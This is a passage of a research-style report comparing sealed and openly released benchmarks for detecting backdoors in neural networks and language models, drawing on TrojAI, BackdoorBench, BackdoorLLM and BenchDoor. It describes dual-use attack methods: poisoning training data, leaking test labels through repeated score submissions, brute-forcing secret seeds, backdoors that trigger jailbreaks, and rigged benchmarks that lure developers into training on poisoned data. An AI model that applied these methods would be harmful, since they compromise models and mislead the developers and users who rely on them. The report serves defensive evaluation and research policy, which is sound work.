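| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.895 |

NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively over-fitted the test set, since several had also passed on the holdout set. That reading is generous, because two of the four teams failed on the holdout set, but their failure does not prove tuning. All five containers were in this comparison because they had passed the first test, and with only 100 models, some may have passed partly by luck that would not carry over to a second test. NIST gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.123 for trojaicy's score.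 If that means plus or minus 0.123, the true value could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.52, a range that includes the pass mark. Both failing teams' detectors still ranked the models well.

In round 4, the evaluators ran the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout models and tracked the scores from one submission to the next. A detector that had memorised its training models should score much better on them than on the other two sets. Tuning to the test models would produce a gap between the test and holdout scores.

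Some submissions showed clear signs of memorising the training models. The first submission from the Purdue and Rutgers team did poorly. Its next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both sealed sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the sealed ones, and passed. SRI's last submission changed in the same way. Without sealed models, the second, third and fourth Purdue and Rutgers submissions would have looked better than the fifth.

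The evaluators did not find that detectors performed significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Another team, from SRI and Stony Brook University, made many submissions without getting close to the pass mark, so repeated attempts alone evidently did not reveal the answers. In a separate analysis of the 14 better detectors, with the training models excluded, a model's data split changed detection accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average.

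These findings suggest that TrojAI's combination of sealed models and limited submissions worked in round 4. They don't show how much each precaution contributed, because there was no comparable round without them. The main comparison also rests on graphs of a few teams' scores. The evaluators had another reason to keep using holdout sets, because combining several detectors into one improved results on the test data, but the combinations did not always do as well on the holdout data.

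### Familiar and unfamiliar triggers

A sealed model can still have a familiar kind of trigger. The trigger types in TrojAI's second round were public, so a high score shows that a detector could find new examples of backdoors its developers had already studied.

Round 4 shows how the organisers introduced new triggers. Its dataset is dated February 2021, but the round opened on 17 December 2020. That day, NIST announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) that a model could now have several triggers at once, and that a trigger could work only under certain conditions. The training data was available with the announcement, so teams could prepare detectors for these changes.

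In the same message, NIST said that it would automatically run all the containers that teams were still sharing with it on the new test models. It would therefore test detectors from earlier rounds on the new triggers before their developers could adapt them. This is the clearest documented case of a TrojAI test on unfamiliar triggers, although it was a by-product of how the server worked. Later tests across rounds were more systematic, and many detectors did poorly on them.

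Reese and colleagues write that sealing allowed them to test detectors on "zero-day" triggers and model types, a term borrowed from software security, where it describes a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. They don't say which round they mean. In rounds with a single backdoored training model, teams cannot have had an example of every trigger in the test, but they may still have known the types from a description.

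Sealing the test models makes a score more trustworthy but does not broaden the test. NIST's *Results* warns that a leaderboard score indicates performance only on the dataset in question, not a detector's general quality.

### Publishing the models and hiding the labels

The detection track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants the test networks themselves, a format that TrojAI's evaluators had rejected. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, entrants received 1,000 labelled networks for training, plus 1,000 unlabelled networks for validation and another 1,000 for the final test. Half of the networks had backdoors. Half of the triggers were patches and half covered the whole image, and the organisers announced these types in advance. The *Trojan Detection Challenge* put the test networks online on 17 October 2022, when the final test began.

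Entrants could submit predictions for the validation set five times a day, but for the test set only five times in total. The limit was necessary because a score can reveal a label. Suppose an entrant gives 999 of the 1,000 networks the same probability of a backdoor and gives the remaining one a higher probability. The ROC-AUC is then 0.501 if that network has a backdoor and 0.499 if it is clean, so each such submission reveals one label. Over the three months of the validation phase, an entrant could have collected about 450 labels this way, although the validation scores did not count towards the final ranking. With five submissions, the same method would have revealed five of the 1,000 test labels.

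The best entry had a ROC-AUC of 0.9998 on the test set, while the best of three established detectors scored 0.737. The winning team used a simple form of weight analysis. This was impressive because the organisers had trained the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones. But the test networks were the same kinds as the training networks, and most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network. Mazeika and colleagues left open whether a single method could do as well.

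Because the organisers gave out the networks, they also had to trust the entrants. They forbade training extra networks, which would have favoured teams with more computing power, but relied on honesty and on checking the winners' code to enforce this. They allowed entrants to analyse the whole test set together, for example by sorting the networks into clusters. A customer with one suspicious network can't do that, so the scores may overstate how well some of the methods would work for that customer.

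### Hiding the triggers

In the 2023 language-model competition, entrants had the model and 200 of its 1,000 triggers, but their best guesses at the other 800 reached a recall of only about 0.16. The organisers limited each method's running time to the equivalent of two days on one A100 chip. The final score was the average of recall and a measure of how well the guesses made the model produce the target output.

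Maloyan and colleagues found that entrants were much better at guessing triggers that worked than at finding the ones the organisers had planted. Even the best entries missed most of the planted triggers, but they would have looked far more successful if the organisers had checked only whether the guesses worked. The low recall also shows that publishing the model and a fifth of the triggers did not reveal the rest, at least to the methods entrants tried.

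*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an image competition with 12 known triggers and four secret ones. Entrants made pictures or captions to help other people recognise the known triggers. Methods struggled with triggers that changed the style of the picture. An entrant who knows that the trigger is a clownfish can keep adjusting a method until the picture looks like a clownfish, and the secret triggers offered a check on this.

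The four secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, all ordinary objects in a photograph. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods reliably, but a team would be very unlikely to name all four by luck. The organisers revealed the answers afterwards.

The SaTML organisers asked entrants to find the secret triggers "by any means necessary", including their own judgement. One of the two perfect entries produced a list of concepts to which the backdoored network was unusually sensitive, and a person could use the method to test further guesses. TrojAI's evaluators had sealed their models to prevent such human involvement. The SaTML organisers wanted to know whether the methods helped people understand a network, and sealing the model would have prevented them from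 finding out.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Space Agency's 2025 competition, which combined public models with a two-part hidden test. Entrants examined 45 networks that forecast a spacecraft's sensor readings. They had to work out the shape of each trigger, a short pattern in the readings that a backdoored network repeated in its forecast. They knew how long the triggers were and roughly what they did, and they had a clean version of the network and the data used to train it.

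The score was the average error as a share of the trigger's range, with each error capped at 1. During the three-month competition, entrants could submit three times a day and see their score on 15 of the triggers. The other 30 determined the final ranking, and entrants didn't know which triggers were in which group. These 30 served the same purpose as a TrojAI holdout set, but the organisers didn't have to run entrants' software.

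The winner's average error was 0.044, compared with 0.150 for the organisers' method and 0.173 for answering "no trigger" every time. Only about half of the 217 teams beat the "no trigger" answer and 34% beat the organisers' method, many of them using a program that one entrant had shared publicly.

Competitors could still infer some information about the triggers. The winner assumed that people had designed them, so he began his search with simple shapes such as rectangles and triangles. He took their likely size from an example in the competition's documentation. Both assumptions were reasonable, but a real attacker might not use simple shapes or publish an example. Kotowski and colleagues had included one irregular trigger to test whether methods could go beyond simple patterns, and only a few top teams reconstructed it accurately.

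The organisers had also included a network with no backdoor, to see whether methods would report a nonexistent trigger. The second-place team noticed that its program never settled on an answer for this network, so the team set the answer to zero by hand. The inference was sensible, but a customer can learn little from it about what the program would do unaided.

| Competition | What entrants could download | What stayed hidden | Best result |
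|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, round 1 (2020) | Labelled training models | Test and holdout models | ROC-AUC of 0.971 on the holdout set |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, detection track (2022) | All models and the training labels | Test labels | ROC-AUC of 0.9998 |
| Language-model challenge (2023) | The model, all targets and 200 triggers | 800 triggers | Recall of about 0.16 |
| SaTML competition (2024) | The network and 12 triggers | Four triggers | Two entries found all four |
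| Trojan Horse Hunt (2025) | 45 models and a clean version | Trigger shapes | Average error of 0.044 |

In the last four competitions, entrants could obtain working backdoored models during the contest. The organisers held back only what they needed for scoring, and this was enough to separate good methods from poor ones. TrojAI needed more secrecy because its purpose was to test programs that run without human help. Organisers who want to test detectors on a completely new type of trigger also have to seal the models, since entrants who have them can start studying the trigger at once.

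### The costs of sealing

Sealed testing makes software errors slow to fix. Research code often needs its author on hand while it runs, but TrojAI's teams could not watch their programs run. After a failure, a team had to rebuild the container, upload it, wait up to ten minutes for the server to find it, and then wait for the run and the next leaderboard update. NIST provided a separate server with a few public models for quick checks. This helped with programs that would not start, but not with errors that appeared only on a sealed model.

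Sealing the test models may also discourage people from entering. Kotowski and colleagues count at most 31 teams in any TrojAI round, compared with 217 in the Trojan Horse Hunt, and Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation than they got. Another possible reason for the difference is that the Trojan Horse Hunt ran on Kaggle, a popular website for data competitions, where entrants only had to upload a file of answers.

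Sealing the models also makes everyone depend on one organiser. NIST chose the models and the scoring and ran every official test, at first on four virtual machines. Because it scored entries by cross-entropy, teams had to spend time adjusting probabilities whether or not they thought it useful. Other researchers cannot repeat a test or try a different measure until the organiser publishes the models. If the organiser closes the server without publishing them, nobody can use that part of the benchmark again.

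The most serious drawback of sealing is that outsiders cannot check the test for mistakes. Two models in TrojAI's first test set were wrongly labelled. A detector that correctly gave each of them only a 1% chance of having a backdoor would have had a loss of 4.605 on each. Together, the two labelling errors would have added 0.092 to its average loss over 100 models, more than a quarter of the pass mark. A team with an unexpectedly poor score could not have inspected the models to find out why.

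Entrants in the 2022 challenge could at least look for such problems. The rules of the *Trojan Detection Challenge* banned "features that are clearly loopholes", such as accidental differences in how the organisers had saved clean and backdoored networks, and asked entrants to report any they found. The organisers replaced the detection track's validation set on 25 July, a week after the competition opened. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) has since marked the first version of its data as deprecated because of a loophole in the original validation set, but does not record who found it. If a sealed test has the same kind of flaw as its public training models, a detector can learn to exploit it without its developers noticing, and only the organisers can find out.

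## What open release makes possible

Outsiders can do little with a sealed benchmark except submit a detector and read its score. If the organisers publish the models, data and code, other researchers can repeat results and look for errors in the benchmark, such as wrong labels. They can also compare methods using the same networks, poisoned data and measure of success. People who download the published models don't have to pay to train their own.

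### Repeating a result

*TRIGS* (2023), which introduced a detector, reported that most work on defences had used private datasets of backdoored networks, usually with few models. Anyone who doubted a published score had to rebuild the networks from a description.

A rebuilt network can behave quite differently from the original. Attackers usually choose at random which training images to poison, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *BackdoorBench* that attack success varied widely when they repeated the same attack. They compared random choice with three rules based on how confidently a clean network classified each image. The choice of images mattered when 1% of them were poisoned but made little difference at 10%. So at low levels of poisoning, other researchers need the poisoned data or a list of the poisoned images, as well as the code, to repeat a result closely.

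BackdoorBench is an open collection of code, data and trained networks, built mainly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. A visitor to its website picks an image dataset, a network design, an attack, a defence and the share of images that are poisoned, then downloads the poisoned data and the trained network. With these files, the visitor can check any result on the leaderboard or try a new defence on the same network.

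BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, leaves out methods that have too many settings or whose results varied even when the settings stayed the same. This makes sense for software that other people have to run. But the published results of those methods most need checking, and BackdoorBench can't be used to check them.

### What changed under common conditions

BackdoorBench grew from eight attacks and nine defences in its first version, in 2022, to 20 attacks and 32 defences by 2024. Some defences filter training data, some change how a network is trained, and others repair a finished network or screen its inputs. Wu and colleagues ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four image collections and four network designs, with between 0.1% and 10% of the training images poisoned. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

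The benchmark was built because developers tended to test a new method against only a few earlier ones, on a few networks and datasets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) had already shown the danger of such narrow testing by finding that the success of poisoning and backdoor attacks depended heavily on the test set-up.

One of BackdoorBench's measures of a defence is (*A* − *C* + 1)/2, where *A* is the fall in attack success rate and *C* is the fall in clean accuracy, each counted as zero if the figure rises. A defence that changes neither figure scores 0.5, while one that cuts attack success from 95% to 15% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores (0.80 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.89.

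Several common beliefs turned out to hold only under certain conditions, including the belief that poisoning more images makes an attack stronger. This was generally true without a defence, but against four defences that retrain the network, mostly on a small set of clean images, attack success first rose with the share of poisoned images and then fell sharply. In one attack that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, a network trained with 5% of the images poisoned already classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly, so retraining changed it little. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed it much more. This finding is useful to defenders, but attackers can also use it to avoid poisoning too many images.

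Many researchers had observed that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for most attacks, but not for the small BadNets patch. A defence called ABL uses this difference in speed to pick out poisoned images early in training. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, ABL set aside 500 suspicious images. All 500 were clean when 5% of the training images were poisoned, and all 500 were poisoned when the level was 10%. A paper that tested only one of these levels could have reported either complete failure or complete success.

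Most defences easily removed BadNets backdoors but did much worse against Blended, an old attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Most also did worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets. Testing a defence only on BadNets and small datasets would therefore have made it look better than it was. Most attacks and defences were also sensitive to a few of their own settings. For defences that remove suspicious parts of a network, how much they were set to remove very strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy.

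Other researchers can extend the comparison because the code is public. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a study that added five defences to BackdoorBench's software and ran 122,236 experiments, more than ten times as many as the original study. It covered 16 defences and 288 attack scenarios, and varied how much data the defender had. But the researchers used BackdoorBench's default settings for each attack. If a default makes an attack look weaker than it is, both studies will underestimate that attack, and their agreement will wrongly look like independent confirmation.

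### BackdoorLLM and the need for a baseline

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of comparison to models that write text. The benchmark has eight attacks and seven defences, and Li, Huang and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments on six models and seven types of task. Five of the attacks poison training data. The others edit the model's weights, manipulate its internal activity or tamper with the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

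The jailbreaking results show why a common baseline matters. Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. For the backdoored models, this share is an average over the five data-poisoning attacks.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Original, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
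|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 83.2% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

The backdoor made a large difference in the Llama model. An attacker would have gained very little from it in the Mistral model, because the original model already complied with most harmful requests. A paper that reported only the success rate with the trigger, shown in the last column, would have hidden this difference, since the attacks appear to work equally well on both models by that measure.

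How well an attack works can depend on its purpose. A trigger based on the year 2024 made a backdoored Llama-2-13B-Chat refuse ordinary requests 93% of the time, but changed the sentiment of its answers as intended only 13% of the time. In general, larger models were more resistant to weight-editing attacks, while models that reasoned better were more vulnerable to attacks on their reasoning. The defences were largely ineffective, particularly against jailbreaking.

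Li and colleagues made the benchmark "fully open to the community" and said they wanted it to be a foundation for studying backdoors in text-generating models. They encouraged others to extend it, work together and develop better defences. They had benefited from openness themselves, reproducing three of the eight attacks with the original researchers' published code and settings. These are good reasons for research access, but the decision is harder because current defences mostly fail to stop the attacks. That makes the material urgent for defenders but also useful to attackers who download it.

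### Ten published attacks and three kinds of trace

A study from October 2026 shows what researchers can learn by bringing published attacks together. Developers often call an attack stealthy when people can't easily see its trigger. Wu and colleagues had measured this kind of stealth by comparing the quality of clean and poisoned images, and found that most attacks did well.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested ten published backdoor attacks on four image collections, mainly using one network design. They looked for traces of each attack by measuring how much the trigger changed the image, whether the network's internal representations of triggered images were distinguishable from those of clean images, and whether the backdoor was concentrated in a few parts of the network.

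They then checked whether different measures ranked the attacks in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Measures of change to the image mostly gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.69. Their average correlation with measures of concentration in the network was −0.28, so attacks that changed the image less tended to leave slightly stronger traces inside the network.

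BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, left the smallest trace in the input. Adap-Patch left the smallest trace in the network's internal representations, and Grond left the smallest in its weights. Defences tended to do best against attacks that left the kind of trace they check for, which is a reason to combine different defences.

Some of the small traces came from backdoors that barely worked. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded the 15 of 76 cases with an attack success rate below 60%, the same three attacks still came first, but Adap-Patch had only two cases left, so its first place is weak evidence. They also found that some attacks did not carry over to other network designs. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on the main network but only 22% of the time on a small vision transformer, a newer kind of image network.

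This comparison required working versions of attacks from many groups, but those groups did not have to publish immediately. BadNets had been public for nine years, so a delay of a few months in 2017 would not have affected the study.

### Who found TrojAI's bugs?

Open release should also help people find mistakes in a benchmark, and TrojAI's dataset bugs are an obvious test of this. In the first round, a bug in the software that embedded triggers caused some models to be wrongly labelled "poisoned". NIST's notice to participants lists four such models by number, two in the training set and two in the test set. NIST's page for the dataset gives six, but the notice is probably right because it identifies each model. NIST told people not to use these models, but did not say who had found the bug or how.

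TrojAI announced in *Round6 Is Now Live* (2021) that its sixth round had opened on 22 March. About three hours later, it reported a bug in the dataset and took the leaderboard offline. The round reopened on 24 March with new training and test data. TrojAI did not explain the bug or say who found it. The organisers had not yet posted the download links when the round opened, so outsiders may not have had the data when the bug was found.

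The organisers could have found both bugs themselves, or a team could have noticed an odd score, so neither case is evidence that publication helped anyone find an error. Publication clearly helped after the first round's bug was found, because the notice identified which downloaded models to discard. Such notices have to reach later users too. *DeBUGCN* (2025) describes a detector tested on 752 models from the first round's training and test sets, the two sets that contained the faulty models.

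An outsider would have needed more than the models and their labels to find the first bug. If a detector classifies a model labelled "poisoned" as clean, either the label or the detector could be wrong. The simplest check is to put the supposed trigger on some images and see whether the model's predictions change. This requires the trigger instance or the poisoned data, which an organiser might be more reluctant to publish.

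There is better evidence that publication helps outsiders find gaps in a benchmark. Edraki and colleagues pointed out that the triggers in TrojAI's early public rounds all made models assign images from many classes to a single class, or did some variation of this. A public collection of 3,600 models from another project had only triggers that made models mistake one class for one other, and it used a single network design. *TRIGS* noted that TrojAI's images were synthetic and that existing collections had at most 200 classes, so it introduced a new collection with 1,000 classes.

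### Reusing the models

TrojAI's 19,264 official models take up about 3.3 terabytes. By Reese and colleagues' counts for each round, 8,770 were training models and the other 10,494 were test and holdout models. Releasing the test and holdout models after each round therefore more than doubles the total available to researchers. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), another detector paper that used TrojAI, says the training, test and holdout sets are all available from the programme's homepage.

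At 5 to 10 hours each, replacing the 1,000 training models from the first round would take one A100 chip between seven and 14 months. At an assumed but plausible rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $10,000 to $20,000. A researcher can instead download the entire first round, including the test and holdout models, which takes up about 123 gigabytes. This matters most to small groups, since a large company could easily afford the training.

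In May 2025, NIST also published the programme's 28,235 leftover models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that they "should not be considered high quality" and that users should check the information supplied with each one. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, since more than half of the models come from one language round and another 5,469 come from a round on malicious Android apps.

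Open release lets outsiders use even poor models to test detectors on weak backdoors, as the TrojAI evaluators did with some of the rejected models. But the evaluators had access to the models before NIST published them, so their own results did not depend on open release.

Some evidence suggests that researchers outside TrojAI have used its data. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, said that the data seemed to have become a standard for research on these attacks. He gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute, an outside organisation that used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Reese also counted a little over 150 publications, but these came from the programme's own teams and evaluators, so they are not evidence of outside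 use. He had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, and according to the final report, the programme engaged outside researchers less than its organisers had hoped.

As the programme was ending, SIGNAL Media wrote that the programme's final report "may or may not be publicly released". The report came out in January 2026 and included the model counts for each round, the tests of detectors across rounds and the results on weak backdoors. Without it, outsiders could have repeated some of this work from the models and the leaderboard, but not easily, because they would also have needed the teams' detectors.

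### Tuning, and how soon researchers need the material

Developers and attackers can both tune their methods to an open benchmark much more easily than to a sealed one. Developers could gain a lot from this, since BackdoorBench's results show that one setting can determine whether a defence works. Tajalli and colleagues warn that any fixed benchmark "can be gamed" by attackers who optimise directly against its measures, and they recommend reporting many different measures instead of a single score.

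A sealed server can also compare detectors on equal terms, as TrojAI's did, but it gives only the scores that the organiser chose to calculate. Tajalli and colleagues could not have done their study through such a server, because they themselves had to examine the networks' weights and internal activity and put triggers on images.

Most of the benefits depend on access to particular parts of the benchmark, and many of them can wait until a contest is over.

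| Use | What researchers need | Can it wait until testing ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a detector's score | Test models, labels and detector code | Yes |
| Repeating an attack | Poisoned data, settings and preferably the code | Yes |
| Checking whether a label is right | The model, its label and the trigger | Yes, but too late to correct the contest |
| Developing a weight-analysis detector | Many labelled training models | No |
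| Testing attacks on a new network design | The insertion tool or attack code | Usually |

Labelled training models are the main exception, because teams need them before they can enter. Errors in the test set are harder to deal with. If outsiders discover a wrong label only after the organisers publish the models, the organisers can recalculate the scores, but teams may already have spent months adjusting their detectors based on a faulty test.

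## Arrangements between full release and full secrecy

An organiser can also publish a benchmark later, publish only some of it, or give it only to some people. The main arrangements are release after a delay, an open insertion tool with secret random draws, code without poisoned models, access on request, and a published hash that commits organisers to their answers. Each protects against different harms, and researchers' stated reasons do not always fit the arrangement they chose.

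### Releasing the material later

Delayed release is the best arrangement for test models. TrojAI's first round used it to keep teams from fitting detectors directly to the sealed models while still letting other researchers reproduce the scores later.

Delaying publication helps against attackers only if defenders use the time. USENIX, which runs one of the main computer-security conferences, expects researchers to report a software flaw to the responsible company as soon as they find it. Backdoor researchers often have nobody to tell. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, wrote that coordinated disclosure did not apply to their attack because they had found no flaw in a particular product. Delaying such a paper would give defenders no head start unless the researchers privately sent it to people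 who build detectors.

Conferences already allow some delays. Authors with a paper at the August 2026 USENIX symposium could ask for an embargo until the opening day, almost seven months after some final versions were due. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, lets authors keep a new dataset private during review and share it with reviewers through a private link. They must make it public by the final-paper deadline, or the conference may remove the paper.

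An organiser who promises to release files later may never do so, for example because staff leave or money runs out. Depositing the files in an archive that makes them public on a set date reduces this risk.

### An open tool with secret draws

An insertion tool chooses triggers with a random number generator, and the generator's starting value, or seed, determines all its choices. An organiser can publish the tool and the range of settings but keep the seed secret. Researchers can then train any number of practice networks without learning which trigger is in which test network. The seed acts much like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything else about it is public.

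TrojAI's early image rounds came close to this arrangement, since the trigger types were public and only the draws for the test networks were secret. NeurIPS similarly lets authors keep a private holdout set for a new dataset if the public data is the paper's main contribution. They may also publish a test set collected in the same way as the private one.

Keeping the draws secret protects only against tuning, because attackers have the tool and know the trigger types. The protection is also weak when there are few possible triggers, as with TrojAI's five filters.

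Detectors can still do well without knowing the draws. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for a developer who knows some general trigger types, such as patches and filters, and can only run the network on inputs. The program starts with a random trigger and repeatedly changes it to find one that makes the network err more often. It sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks.

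The seed has to be long. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the tool takes a millisecond to regenerate the triggers from a seed, a hundred processors could try every seed in about 12 hours, and an entrant with the test networks could look for the seed whose triggers worked. A random 128-bit seed makes this search impossible in practice.

After the contest, the organiser can reveal the seed so that other researchers can recreate the poisoned data exactly. Their retrained networks may still differ slightly from the originals, because graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

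### Code without the poisoned models

Withholding the backdoored models mainly hinders attackers who can't afford to train their own, but it also forces other researchers to pay for training. It achieves almost nothing for small models, because most attackers can afford to train them.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, one poisoned training example is enough to plant a backdoor in such small models, whether linear models or simple neural networks. Earlier proofs had required either many poisoned examples or an attacker who knew all the training data. This attack requires only general facts, such as the number of training examples and the maximum size of an input. In experiments on seven datasets, the backdoored classifiers gave the attacker's answer on every triggered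 input.

Peinemann and colleagues published all their code, with one program for each figure, and said where to download the datasets. They ran the experiments on a single server processor, so withholding the trained models would hardly have slowed anyone down. They argue that the danger is "far outweighed" by the benefit of letting others develop defences, and add that their work follows a long tradition of research on attacks.

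The researchers did not measure either side of this comparison, but the details of their work support the choice. Readers need the proof to check the result, and the proof already contains the formula for the poisoned example, so the code adds little for an attacker. The attack may also be easy to notice, though the researchers did not study whether a defender would spot it. The poisoned example was no larger than ordinary data on only three of the seven datasets, and on one of those three, the trigger was about four times the size of the largest ordinary image.

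Lee and colleagues studied models that process computer code, for example to find defects, and asked which training examples an attacker should poison if he can poison only a few. Their method scores examples by how much the trigger changes a model's output. With one type of trigger and 0.1% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with about 61% when the poisoned examples were chosen at random. An unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's intended answer about 57% of the time.

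The paper's ethics section calls the capability "not novel in kind" because other researchers had already published code-model backdoors, methods of choosing examples and the triggers. It adds that defenders need to know how few poisoned examples are enough. The paper also says that the poisoned datasets and backdoored models will not be published.

These reasons support publishing the paper but do little to justify withholding the data and models. If the attack adds little to what attackers already have, releasing the files would also add little. Any danger from the improvement in efficiency comes mainly from the scoring method, which the paper describes in full. Lee and colleagues did not test any defences. They point out that defences would have to work with fewer poisoned examples than before, but researchers who want to check this must first rebuild the poisoned datasets.

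Peinemann and colleagues thought their result deserved a paper partly because of its novelty, while Lee and colleagues thought theirs was acceptable to publish because it wasn't new. Under USENIX's ethics guidelines, following earlier work is not enough justification, since the benefits and harms may have changed. A better test is how much each file would help an attacker who has already read the paper.

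### BenchDoor and access on request

When access is on request, researchers must say who they are and why they want the material. This may deter casual attackers and let the owner refuse suspicious requests. Screening requests offers little protection against tuning to the benchmark, since an approved researcher can do that as easily as anyone else. The owner may also refuse honest researchers they don't know, or stop answering requests after changing jobs.

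In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) chose this arrangement for their code but decided not to release their poisoned datasets at all. Their paper shows how an ordinary benchmark, which measures how well a model performs a task, can help an attacker.

An attacker who poisons a dataset needs someone to train a model on it. Most backdoor attacks only try to avoid lowering the model's accuracy, so developers have no particular reason to choose the poisoned data. In a BenchDoor attack, training on the data also raises the model's score on a benchmark. The attacker can supply training data for someone else's benchmark or create their own. Some developers train on a benchmark's test questions to improve their scores, so even poisoned test questions can end up in a model's training data.

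Wu, Hong and colleagues tested five scenarios on three language tasks, with two models of about 3 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples, depending on the task. All 30 combinations produced a higher score and a working backdoor.

| What the attacker poisoned or altered | What the developer trained on | Rise in score (percentage points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
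| Training data only | The training data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Test questions | The test questions | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten questions, without those too similar to the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
| Training and test data | The training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

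The poison may not have caused these gains. For two of the three tasks, the poisoned model was compared with one that had received no further training, and clean data might have raised the score just as much. Training on test questions also raises a score by showing the model the answers. But an attacker needs only a dataset useful enough for people to adopt. The researchers did not test whether developers would adopt theirs, and they ran each combination only once.

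The last row of the table describes a rigged benchmark. The attacker put backdoor examples only in the training data, then added the same clue to the answers in both the training and test data. The model learned the clue and scored well on the test. Someone inspecting the test questions would have found no backdoor examples, and a developer who could see only the score would also have been fooled.

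This is a reason to publish how a benchmark is built, including its sources, its labelling rules and the software that assembled it. Other researchers could then rebuild part of it and compare the result with the released files, which would make changed labels or an unexplained clue much easier to find. Inspecting only the finished data is less reliable. Wu, Hong and colleagues tried two existing filters, and both caught few or none of the poisoned examples. The filters flag unusual examples, but the poisoned ones looked unusually normal, so reversing the filters might work better.

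Hidden benchmarks can have other problems that outsiders can't see. Wu, Hong and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps hidden. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation until after OpenAI had announced its score on it. An internal review later found errors in some of the questions.

The same concern applies to backdoor benchmarks, although BenchDoor did not test it. A dishonest organiser could label one kind of backdoored network as clean, and a weight-analysis detector trained on those labels might learn to miss such networks. Outsiders can check for this only if they know how the organiser made each network.

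Wu, Hong and colleagues cite the risk of misuse to justify their restrictions. This is a good reason to withhold the poisoned datasets, since someone with no skill could upload them under a new name and wait for developers to use them. It is a weaker reason to restrict the code, because the paper explains how to construct the poisoned examples and a coding agent could probably write the rest. The restrictions also conflict with the researchers' hope that others will examine benchmarks more closely, because people developing better filters need poisoned examples to test them. In the ethics section, the researchers promise to review each request carefully but give no criteria or time limit.

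### Committing to hidden answers

An organiser can publish a hash of the hidden answers before a contest and the answers themselves afterwards, to prove that the answers have not changed. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, like the checksums in the Caffe Model Zoo. The same file always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to find a different file that gives it too. Anyone can therefore compute the hash of the released answers and check that it matches the one published earlier.

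The file must also contain a long random number, so that entrants can't learn anything useful from the hash. TrojAI's round of April 2024 had only 12 test models, so there were 4,096 possible sets of "clean" and "poisoned" labels. Without the random number, an entrant could have quickly hashed them all and seen which one matched. The organiser reveals the number together with the answers.

A hash makes secrecy easier to trust by showing that the organiser did not change an answer after seeing the entries, but it does not directly reduce any of the three harms. It takes almost no effort, and it can also cover the test models, so researchers can later confirm that the published models are the ones used in the contest.

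An organiser can also publish a hash of the seed for the secret draws. He could still try many seeds beforehand and choose one that favours a particular detector. To prevent this, he can agree to combine his seed with a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after he publishes the hash. The combined seed stays secret until he reveals his part.

A hash can't show that the answers are right. If NIST had published one before TrojAI's first round, it would still have matched the wrong labels. A hash would not have revealed FrontierMath's funding or its faulty questions either.

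No well-known backdoor benchmark appears to have used a hash in this way. Some researchers make a similar commitment by registering their criteria before they see the results.

### What conferences require

USENIX Security introduced an open-science policy in 2025. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who do not make their data and code permanently public lose their place at the conference, even after conditional acceptance. The 2026 rules set an earlier deadline, requiring authors to make this material available when they submitted the paper.

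USENIX's rules for 2026 contain an exception that fits backdoor research well. Authors may withhold material to stop people from using an attack before defences are in place, but they must explain this in the paper. In its call for artifacts, USENIX adds that authors who can't share everything should still share what they can, such as the source code.

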